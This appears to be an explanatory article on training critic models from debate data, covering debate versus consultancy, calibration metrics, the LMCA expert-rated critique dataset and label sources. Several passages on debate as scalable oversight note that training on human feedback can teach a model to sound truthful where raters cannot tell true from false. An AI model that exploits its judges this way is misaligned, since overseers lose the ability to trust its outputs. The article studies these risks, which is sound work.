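# Training a critic model on debate data to score reasoning accurately and with calibrated confidence

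## What a reasoning critic does and how its scores are tested

A reasoning critic is a language model that reads an argument by a person or another model and returns a number for how good the argument is. Papers also call such a model a judge, verifier, evaluator or reward model, depending on its job. "Judge" can also mean, more narrowly, a critic (human or model) that must decide which side of a debate is right. Any general-purpose language model can attempt to score arguments from a prompt, but a trained critic has learned to do so from examples. Here, those examples come from debate in a broad sense, meaning arguments that appear with objections or rival answers, plus an expert's rating, a judge's verdict or a known correct answer.

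*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a short debate that shows the task. Two copies of a model can read a short story, but the judge, a third model, cannot. They debate why a family in the story is travelling together. One debater answers that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a family member, Reba, on having "all the babies we want". The other answers that they travel to make money, and quotes Grampa on his hundred million dollars. The first debater then calls Grampa's remark a personal grievance, and the second replies that Reba is only talking about having children. The judge reads all four speeches, picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

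### Debate, consultancy and the demand for critics

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two debaters argue before a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Bali over Alaska for a holiday. The opponent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first debater replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can weigh each of these points even if they would not have thought of any of them.

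Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy in an experiment with human debaters and human judges who could not read the story in question. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy also distorts confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

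Human judging is slow, which is one reason to want a trained critic. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. A critic could also sort arguments so that a human overseer looks at the doubtful ones first. When a group of models answers the same question, confidence scores can determine how much each answer counts. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) improved accuracy this way, though its models scored their own answers. A critic's score can also serve as a reward, the quantity another model is trained to increase, and Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge for that purpose.

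They had first tried GPT-4-Turbo without extra training. It gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Even if the consultant was wrong every time GPT-4-Turbo disagreed, the model could have been right at most 78% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, so this is better evidence that the fault can occur than that current models have it.

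### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller set of examples of one task. For a critic, an example is an argument with its context as the input and a rating or verdict as the output. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that most small projects now use, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

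$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, training adjusts about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

Training an adapter instead of the full model seems to sacrifice little performance on datasets of the size that critics usually have. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what they could store. The critic in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 project that used expert ratings of philosophical critiques, is a rank-16 adapter on an open model with 27 billion parameters.

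### Three things a score can mean

A score of 0.8 on one side's case in a debate could mean that its answer is probably right, that its reasoning is sound, or that readers will find it persuasive. In the story debate, exactly one of the two answers is correct, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Soundness scores don't have to. A strict reader could give both speeches low soundness scores, because Reba's wish for babies is poor evidence of missionary work and the story doesn't give Grampa's fortune as a reason for the trip.

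*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) pairs short positions, mostly philosophical, with critiques that experts rated by hand on a detailed rubric. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques conclude that the argument fails to bridge the gap. One finds a hidden "ought" in the first premise, which is a mistake because that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. The other finds it in the second premise, which supports the conclusion only if it means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the good one 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. A critic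 that scored only conclusions would have to rate the two the same. Claude Opus 4, when prompted to rate the mistaken critique, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

The critic scores the soundness of an argument because fields like philosophy and AI strategy have no answer key for checking the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues hypothesize that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how good an argument for it is, and their own check gives this some support. Four to six raters scored a set of 52 critiques and then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, though three stayed large. In one case, the raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

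Persuasion is the easiest of the three to measure because it needs no answer key or expert. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines it as judge approval, the rate at which a judge picks a given debater's answer. In the paper's debates, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But in consultancy, where nobody replies to the consultant, judges grew less accurate as the consultant grew more persuasive. This matters for a critic that learns from human verdicts, because a verdict records what convinced a judge and only indirectly what was true. Michael and colleagues make the same point about training on human feedback in general, which teaches a model to sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

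### Two senses of calibration

A critic is calibrated when its scores agree with what they stand for. If a score is the probability that an answer is right, about 80% of the answers that the critic scores at 0.8 should be right. If a score is a rating of an argument's quality, experts should rate the arguments that the critic scores at 0.8 at about 0.8 on average.

A critique's quality score is easy to confuse with the probability that it is correct, because both run from 0 to 1. One critique in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues objects that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, still forces voters to think strategically. Four experts rated its correctness at 0.96 or higher and its overall quality between 0.27 and 0.35. They had almost no doubt that its claims were true but thought it did limited damage to the position, so an overall score near 0.3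 does not mean the critique has a 30% chance of being right.

### Ten arguments and three critics

We can define the standard measures with a small invented example. Suppose experts have judged four of ten arguments sound and the other six unsound. Critic A scores five of the arguments 0.9, and three of those are sound. It scores the remaining five 0.1, and one of those is sound.

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, where any score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "sound". Critic A's verdicts are correct for three arguments in the high group and four in the low group, so its accuracy is 70%.

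A critic is good at *ranking* if it gives sound arguments higher scores than unsound ones, whatever the scores are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound argument outscores a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting half. For example, four sound and six unsound arguments make 24 pairs. Critic A orders 12 of them correctly, reverses 2 and ties 10, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 on average for random scoring.

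*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts arguments with similar scores into groups, or bins, and averages the gap between score and outcome. Damani and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $N$ is the number of cases, conf is the mean score in the bin and acc is the share of cases that turned out well (here, the share of sound arguments). Critic A's high group has a mean score of 0.9 and a sound share of 0.6, a gap of 0.3. Its low group has a gap of 0.1. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.20.

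The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the critic's score and the outcome, with sound arguments coded 1 and unsound ones 0. Lower is better. Critic A gets 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the idea to Winkler and Murphy, who in 1968 defined it as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score if and only if the reported probabilities match the forecaster's real judgment. If an argument has a 60% chance of being sound, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, which is the lowest possible, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.33. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of its square, reporting 1.0 would give the lowest expected penalty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

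Another proper scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges this way, with a small deduction for each extra round of debate. Before that deduction, a judge who reported 90% confidence in an answer lost 0.15 points if right and 3.32 if wrong, while a judge who reported 50% lost 1 point either way.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that it depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. If all ten of Critic A's scores go into one bin, the mean score is 0.5 and the sound share is 0.4, so the ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.10 even though the critic hasn't changed.

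A second critic has a worse problem. It gives every argument a score of 0.4, which makes it useless for deciding which arguments to trust. Yet its ECE is zero, because four in ten arguments are sound, and its Brier score of 0.24 is slightly better than Critic A's. Changing Critic A's two scores from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.20, without changing its accuracy or ranking.

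| Critic | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9 and 0.1) | 70% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Always 0.4 | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| A, moved to 0.6 and 0.2 | 70% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last two columns come from an old result in weather forecasting, which Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews for machine learning. The Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

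$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the mix of sound and unsound arguments, and is 0.24 for any set that is 40% sound. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a score and the share of arguments with that score that are sound. Discrimination is how far those shares spread out around the overall 40%. Critic A can partly tell sound arguments from unsound ones but loses the benefit by giving extreme scores, while the constant critic can't tell them apart at all. A single Brier score may not reveal either problem, and ECE doesn't detect a lack of discrimination, so an evaluation has to measure calibration and discrimination separately.

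The same problem occurs in real systems. Earlier work had recommended a method for correcting image classifiers' scores because it gave the lowest calibration error. When Resin re-examined the method on a task with 100 image classes, it cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

Damani and colleagues report a similar split for language models. They compared several ways of assigning confidence to one model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer was the best method for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration was poor, with an ECE of 0.36. A linear predictor that used the model's internal state had a much better ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely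 above chance. The model was right 63% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.23. The linear predictor's Brier score was 0.24, no better than that constant.

One fault is also easier to fix than the other. One line of arithmetic corrected Critic A's extreme scores, but no such adjustment can separate the three sound arguments in its high group from the two unsound ones, because all five have the same score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states more generally that adjusting a score afterwards can make it calibrated but cannot restore information lost when the model reduced the input to that score.

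### When the target is an expert's rating

Expert ratings can take any value between 0 and 1, so a critic's scores can't simply be counted as right or wrong. The obvious substitute is the squared difference between the critic's score and the expert's, but a critic that gives every argument the same score can do well on this measure. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a rule that always answered with the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3. The other models may still have been good at telling arguments apart, because squared error penalizes extreme scores heavily, and an imperfect critic can improve its result just by moving all its scores towards the middle.

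Their main alternative is a ranking error. It takes every pair of critiques of the same position and penalizes the critic for each pair it orders differently from the expert, in proportion to the gap between the expert's two ratings. If the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty is 0.02 for reversing them and 0.01 for a tie. Random scores get 0.173 on this measure, and lower is better. The measure ignores the level of the scores, so a critic could halve every score without changing its error. That is fine for choosing the better of two critiques, but judging whether a model can write a very strong critique requires a score of 0.9 to correspond to an expert's 0.9.

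Correlation has much the same weakness, since halving every score leaves it unchanged too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports results on a later version of this dataset as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a critic with perfect judgment would get about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

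In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of programs, one raw and one cleaned up in each pair. Their rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores as in the human's, a difference that the correlation doesn't reveal. With only one human rater, it is hard to tell whose scores were off.

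## Deciding what to score and collecting the data

Before training a critic, a team has to decide what the critic's scores will mean and find examples that already have such scores. The most detailed public account of this work covers the dataset that the Aunt Dahlia and approval-voting examples came from, which Cooper and colleagues now call LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The dataset covers conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Whether a chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it.

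### Seven ratings for one critique

An entry in LMCA pairs a position with a critique of it, and a rater gives the critique seven numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Centrality*: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
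- *Dead weight*: how much of the text adds nothing to the criticism.
- *Single issue*: whether it makes one objection or several.
- *Overall*: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength are defined so that their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, so Z, which follows from either, is 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z drops to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If that critique halves a reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The probability of Z then falls from 75% to 62.5%, a loss of one sixth, which equals 1/3 × 0.5.

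Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity. A critique might show that approval voting fails some criterion and wrongly add that the criterion is extremely important. One rater may think the critique targets the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may think it targets the claim that approval voting meets this one criterion, and give it low centrality and high strength. The raters still agree about how much damage the critique does. Cooper and colleagues found such cases so common that they don't try to settle them, and they compare only the products of a model's and a person's ratings.

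The rater starts from that product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating. Good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by confusing and mistaken text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

Much of the rubric consists of rules for awkward cases, and anyone writing a new rubric will need such rules too. If nine tenths of a critique is wrong but one argument in it is decisive, the product of its strength and centrality scores is generally the same as for the decisive argument alone, and only its correctness score is lower. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero as an objection to dualism. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. They also rate each objection as if for a reader who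 hasn't heard it before, even if they have.

The Aunt Dahlia critiques show what the separate ratings add. All three raters gave both critiques 1.00 for centrality, since either objection would ruin the argument if it were right. But the critiques differed in strength and correctness. For strength, the critique that the first premise contains an "ought" got 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10, while the critique of the second premise got 1.00 from all three.

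Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique at 0.9 overall and agreed with the experts about its centrality and clarity. In its written reasoning, it noted that the first premise describes a belief, which defeats the critique. It then said that the belief contains a hidden moral claim anyway, and gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that putting rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

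Two measures compare a critic's ratings with an expert's. One is the ranking error, which uses only overall ratings. It averages the penalties for wrongly ordered critiques over all pairs for one position, and then over positions. The other, a weighted rubric loss, uses the whole rubric. With $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the critic's rating and the expert's, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

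If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, because the other ratings of an unintelligible text mean little. Opus 4 rated the bad Aunt Dahlia critique higher than the dataset's main rater did, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

### Where the critiques came from

The first version of LMCA, described in a September 2025 paper, had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. The rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets, language models and the team's own writing. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

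The team chose many of the model-written critiques for their difficulty. They generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them, and looked for those the judges disagreed on most. They also added critiques that the judges had rated highly, some correctly and some mistakenly. A person made the final selection, aiming for a varied and interesting set.

Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, and longer ones take more. By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. At 5 to 15 minutes each, those ratings took roughly 180 to 540 hours of expert work, not counting discussion. The dataset isn't public, but Epoch AI notes that researchers can request access from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team works.

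Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a critic trained on LMCA learns mostly from one expert's judgment. The value of the data depends on how much other experts share that judgment.

### How closely the raters agreed

Three colleagues each rated between 103 and 209 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. Measured against her first ratings, their average loss on the weighted rubric measure was between 0.14 and 0.16. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, had a loss of 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. The colleagues' ratings were closer to Cooper's than the model's were, but not by a wide margin.

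In the more careful check, four to six people rated each of 52 critiques of 19 positions and then discussed them. Raters couldn't see each other's scores until they had submitted their own. They were told to change a rating during discussion only for a reason about the argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

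These figures are biased somewhat in the humans' favor, because the final average is made of their own revised ratings. The humans also have lower ranking error, at 0.007 to 0.024 for their initial ratings compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. But the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is 0.07, so 52 critiques are too few to establish a difference on that measure.

Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing any other person's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had the best model judges' ratings available as she did this, but felt that they added little to the benefit of looking again. If a team has a fixed number of expert hours, it may be worth using some of them to have experts recheck their own ratings.

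Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps in correctness often arose because raters had estimated the share of true claims by eye, and these were easy to fix. Three disagreements stayed large:

- In one, the raters went on finding each other's interpretations implausible.
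- Another concerned a position on which only active interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.
- The last concerned a proposal to force every residential district to match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

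### Are arguments easier to rate than conclusions?

LMCA rests on the premise that people can agree about the quality of an argument more easily than about its conclusion. The raters' discussions partly support this, but nobody asked the same raters how likely they thought the conclusions were, so their disagreement about arguments can't be compared with their disagreement about conclusions. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, and it would be easy to fill by collecting those ratings.

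The study also had only six raters, and four of them wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. People who have worked together on a rubric for months probably share habits of reading that a new group of philosophers wouldn't have.

For some entries, a rater can't judge the critique without taking a side on the conclusion, as when a position depends on the existence of God and the critique simply denies it. Raters also have to decide how much background to assume. For example, one position is that there is little moral difference between using IVF to have a deaf child and making a hearing newborn deaf. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, roughly the idea that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first, but a rater who has the standard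 objections to those views in mind will score it lower. The team tried to balance first impressions against knowledge of the standard objections, but didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

Problems like this support a narrower version of the premise, that arguments are easier to rate with context. Raters have less to guess when writers state what their position assumes and which objections they accept. So it would help to favour positions written this way in a new dataset, along with critiques that make a definite claim.

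Agreement also varies along the scale. When one rater gave 0.01 and another gave 0.1, they could usually find a reason for the difference. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, gaps of less than 0.3 sometimes had no identifiable cause. A critic should be able to learn to tell a hopeless critique from a good one, but a score of 0.45 where the expert gave 0.55 may not be an error.

### Other sources of labels

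Experts are expensive, and several other kinds of debate-style data come with labels already attached. They record different things.

| Source of labels | What the label records | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of critiques | How much an objection damages a position | 5 to 15 minutes of expert time for a short example | A few people's readings and intuitions |
| Human verdicts on debates | Which side convinced a judge, and how firmly | Several people's time for each debate | Depends on the skill of debaters and judge |
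| Scores from debating competitions | How well a speaker performed under the rules | Little beyond transcription | Narrow range of scores |
| Crowd ratings of short arguments | How good an argument seems to non-experts | Low per rating | Little reasoning to assess |
| Solutions with marked errors | Where the reasoning fails | High | Few examples outside mathematics |
| Solutions checked against an answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Almost nothing per label | Ignores the reasoning |

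Human verdicts are the most natural labels for a critic that will judge debates, but they depend on how well the debaters and the judge perform. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes, which could overlap, whenever a judge chose the wrong side of a human debate. In 46% of these debates the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 13% the question was faulty. A critic trained to reproduce the wrong verdicts would learn to reward the better debating performance even when it supported the wrong answer.

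When judges said they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, so a critic trained on their stated confidence may become overconfident too. Judges also differed in skill, and those in the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. Recording who gave each verdict would let the team give more weight to the better judges.

Collecting such verdicts is slow. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to collect 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants, counting from the first pilots to the final results. Arnesen and colleagues combined transcripts from that project with others from Khan and colleagues to get 851 debates and 760 consultancies. They estimate that about 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

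Since the stories in those debates come with reading-comprehension questions, the known answers could replace the verdicts as labels. That would remove the judge's mistakes, but the stories are in the public domain, so a language model may have read them during its original training. Michael and colleagues warn that a judge model could then answer from memory and pay little attention to the debate. They suggest that training on human verdicts may help, though they aren't sure it would fully solve the problem.

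Debating competitions routinely produce scores. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) collected 256 speeches from 32 British Parliamentary debates, in which four teams argue over a motion after 15 minutes of preparation without internet access. Judges score each speech between 50 and 100, taking the viewpoint of an "ordinary intelligent voter", and discount specialist ideas that the speaker doesn't explain. The score also depends partly on how well speakers perform their assigned roles. The first two, for instance, should set out the context, and the last two should identify the main clashes and show that their team won them.

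The speech scores vary little, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. Tiwari and colleagues report that models came within 5 points of the true score about 70% of the time. A critic that always predicted 80.25 would do no worse, because with a standard deviation that small, at least 71% of the speeches must score within 5 points of the average, whatever the distribution. The rankings of the four teams are probably more useful labels than the speech scores.

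VivesDebate is a similar collection from a 2019 university tournament. Its debates were machine-translated from Catalan into English, and Tiwari and colleagues doubt that machine translation can preserve complicated arguments. The debates are all about whether to legalise gestational surrogacy, so they would train a critic on only one topic. Both collections can still supply raw material. LMCA includes 18 positions adapted from DebateBench and 6 from VivesDebate, with new expert ratings of critiques.

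Online debates are another option. *Debatrix* (2024) uses debates from DebateArt, a website where users vote on separate aspects of a debate, such as arguments, sources and conduct, and a weighted average of the votes decides the winner. Voters often score sources and language as ties, so the vote on arguments usually settles the result. This makes the results promising as labels for reasoning, although the votes still reflect what persuaded the site's users.

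IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate humans, produced several datasets of arguments with crowd ratings. Each argument has a single quality rating or a comparison with another argument for the same claim. Cooper and colleagues point out that the arguments are only one or two sentences long and therefore shallow. A critic can't learn from them to notice that the fourth step of an argument doesn't follow from the third. Project Debater also produced full speeches, which *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) uses to test model judges. That collection contained 78 speeches designed to get low scores, which helped identify careless annotators. Including a few obviously bad examples is an easy precaution for any project that relies on unfamiliar raters.

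The labels discussed so far rate a piece of reasoning but don't show where it goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts either confirmed a solution or marked its errors. Recchia and colleagues argue that a critic that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason may fail on harder problems. Detecting such wrong reasons requires marked errors. Marking errors takes experts a long time, so for some of the datasets Recchia and colleagues prompted models to insert flaws and had people review the results. An inserted flaw may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes by accident.

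Mathematics has far more labels of this kind. Recchia and colleagues describe PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. They consider it an open question whether a critic trained on such clear-cut steps would find errors in medicine or law.

Labels from an answer key take the least work to collect, which makes very large datasets possible. A model writes several solutions to a question with a known answer, a program compares the final answers with the key, and each correct solution can be paired with an incorrect one. For *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.5 million examples for training critics of reasoning, with several kinds of label, including pairwise comparisons and checks against a reference answer. That is about 1,700 times the number of critiques in LMCA.

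Bad reasoning can reach a right answer, and labels based on an answer key will then count it as good. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Such labels do little harm if the critic's score is meant to be the probability that an answer is right, but they are errors if the score is meant to measure soundness. So a team that wants probabilities should use an answer key wherever there is one, while a team that wants soundness scores on questions without answers has little choice but to pay experts for at least part of the data.

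### Data for training a better answerer

Some projects train a model on debates so that it gives better answers, and their data can look like critic data. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had several models debate a question until the models agreed or ran out of rounds. The researchers then removed the back-and-forth, kept the useful reasoning and trained a single model on it, with the largest reward for giving the group's final answer. Accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of hard arithmetic problems, rose by an average of 8.9 points across six models.

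This data would be poor for training a critic because it leaves out the objections and most examples of bad reasoning. Its labels are whatever answers the group agreed on or voted for, which may be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with the standard debate prompt, models dropped correct answers to copy a confident but mistaken peer. This happened in 28% of debates among groups of three small models, and the team had to write a new prompt to reduce it.

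*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) kept more of the disagreement. Pairs of models that could see an image debated questions about it whenever their answers differed, and a text-only judge chose an answer and explained why. The explanations became training data for models that answer questions about images. The judge was right in about 60% of these disagreements, while the individual models had been right in 31% to 55%. That accuracy is good enough to improve a model that answers questions, but a critic trained on the same verdicts would learn from labels that are wrong about 40% of the time.

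### Choosing the examples

Whatever the source of the labels, the choice of examples affects what a critic can learn and what a test of it can show.

Each position needs several critiques of differing quality. In the first version of LMCA, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, so they contributed nothing to the ranking error, and many others had only bad critiques. The average has since risen from 2.2 critiques per position to 2.6. Adding more weak critiques doesn't solve the problem. If a position has one good critique and ten very bad ones, most comparisons are between two very bad ones, and the results depend partly on whether an expert happened to rate a critique 0.02 or 0.05. Close variants of the same critique are more useful. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques share a conclusion and much of their wording, so a critic can only tell them apart by following the argument.

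Having experts rate the critiques on which strong model judges disagree is a good use of their time, because those critiques are hard for existing models. But this selection skews the sample. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out that the weak model-written critiques in LMCA are to some extent the ones that fool model judges, though the effect is probably mild. An untrained model will do worse on a test set chosen this way than on ordinary critiques, and the benefit of training may look larger. It is safer to use the hard cases mainly for training and to keep a random sample for testing.

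All critiques of one position should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a critic trained on the good Aunt Dahlia critique has already been shown where the hidden "ought" is when it scores the bad one in the test. Debates about the same source should also be kept together. Arnesen and colleagues dropped test questions if a training transcript was about the same story, which left 433 questions. Michael and colleagues similarly let each human participant judge only one question per story. Translations and rewrites of a critique should go on the same side as the original.

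Finally, a critique's author and length should not predict its quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that they do in LMCA. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong, so the team suspects that a model could do well on the dataset just by picking up on such differences. Hiding the source from raters doesn't solve this, because they can often tell when a language model wrote something. The direct remedy is to collect more strong critiques by models and more long, polished, bad critiques by people. Training a simple predictor on length and authorship alone would quickly show how bad the problem is. If it ranks critiques nearly as well as the critic does, the critic's score on that test is weak evidence that it understands arguments.

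## Training on expert ratings of arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether a few hundred ratings from LMCA can turn a language model into a better critic of arguments. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to predict the overall rating an expert had given each critique. After training, the model's ranking of new critiques was closer to the expert's than before, but not as close as the ranking by Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic.

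### One digit instead of written reasoning

Language models usually produce a rating on LMCA by reasoning step by step and finishing with a number. The number varies from run to run, so getting a stable rating requires averaging several runs, which is slow. This approach also makes training awkward, because teaching a model to reason this way by imitation requires examples of good reasoning that end in the right rating. LMCA has the ratings but few written comments, and writing a full explanation takes an expert far more work than giving a number.

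A language model could write the missing explanations. *TRACT* (2025), a method for training judges that reason before they score, accepts example reasoning from either people or a model. This seems risky for philosophical arguments. Opus 4's explanation of its rating for the bad Aunt Dahlia critique was fluent but wrong, and a critic that imitated it would learn the mistake. Keeping only explanations that end near the expert's rating would remove this explanation, but it would still let through those that reach an accurate rating by bad reasoning.

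The researchers avoided the problem by leaving out written reasoning altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. The prompt shows the model a position and a critique, asks how good the critique is all things considered, and describes what high, middling and low ratings mean. It is a prompt by Cooper and colleagues with a new ending, which asks for a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. Before a language model produces any text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers keep the values for the ten digits and rescale them to add up to 1.
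3. The score is the average of the digits, each weighted by its probability.

If $p_d$ is the probability of digit $d$, dividing by 9 puts the average on the experts' scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p_d$$

Suppose the model gives 20% to the digit 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8. The average is 7.1, and the score is 0.79. The calculation isn't random, so one run is enough. Training needs only the expert's rating, because the model produces no reasoning to correct.

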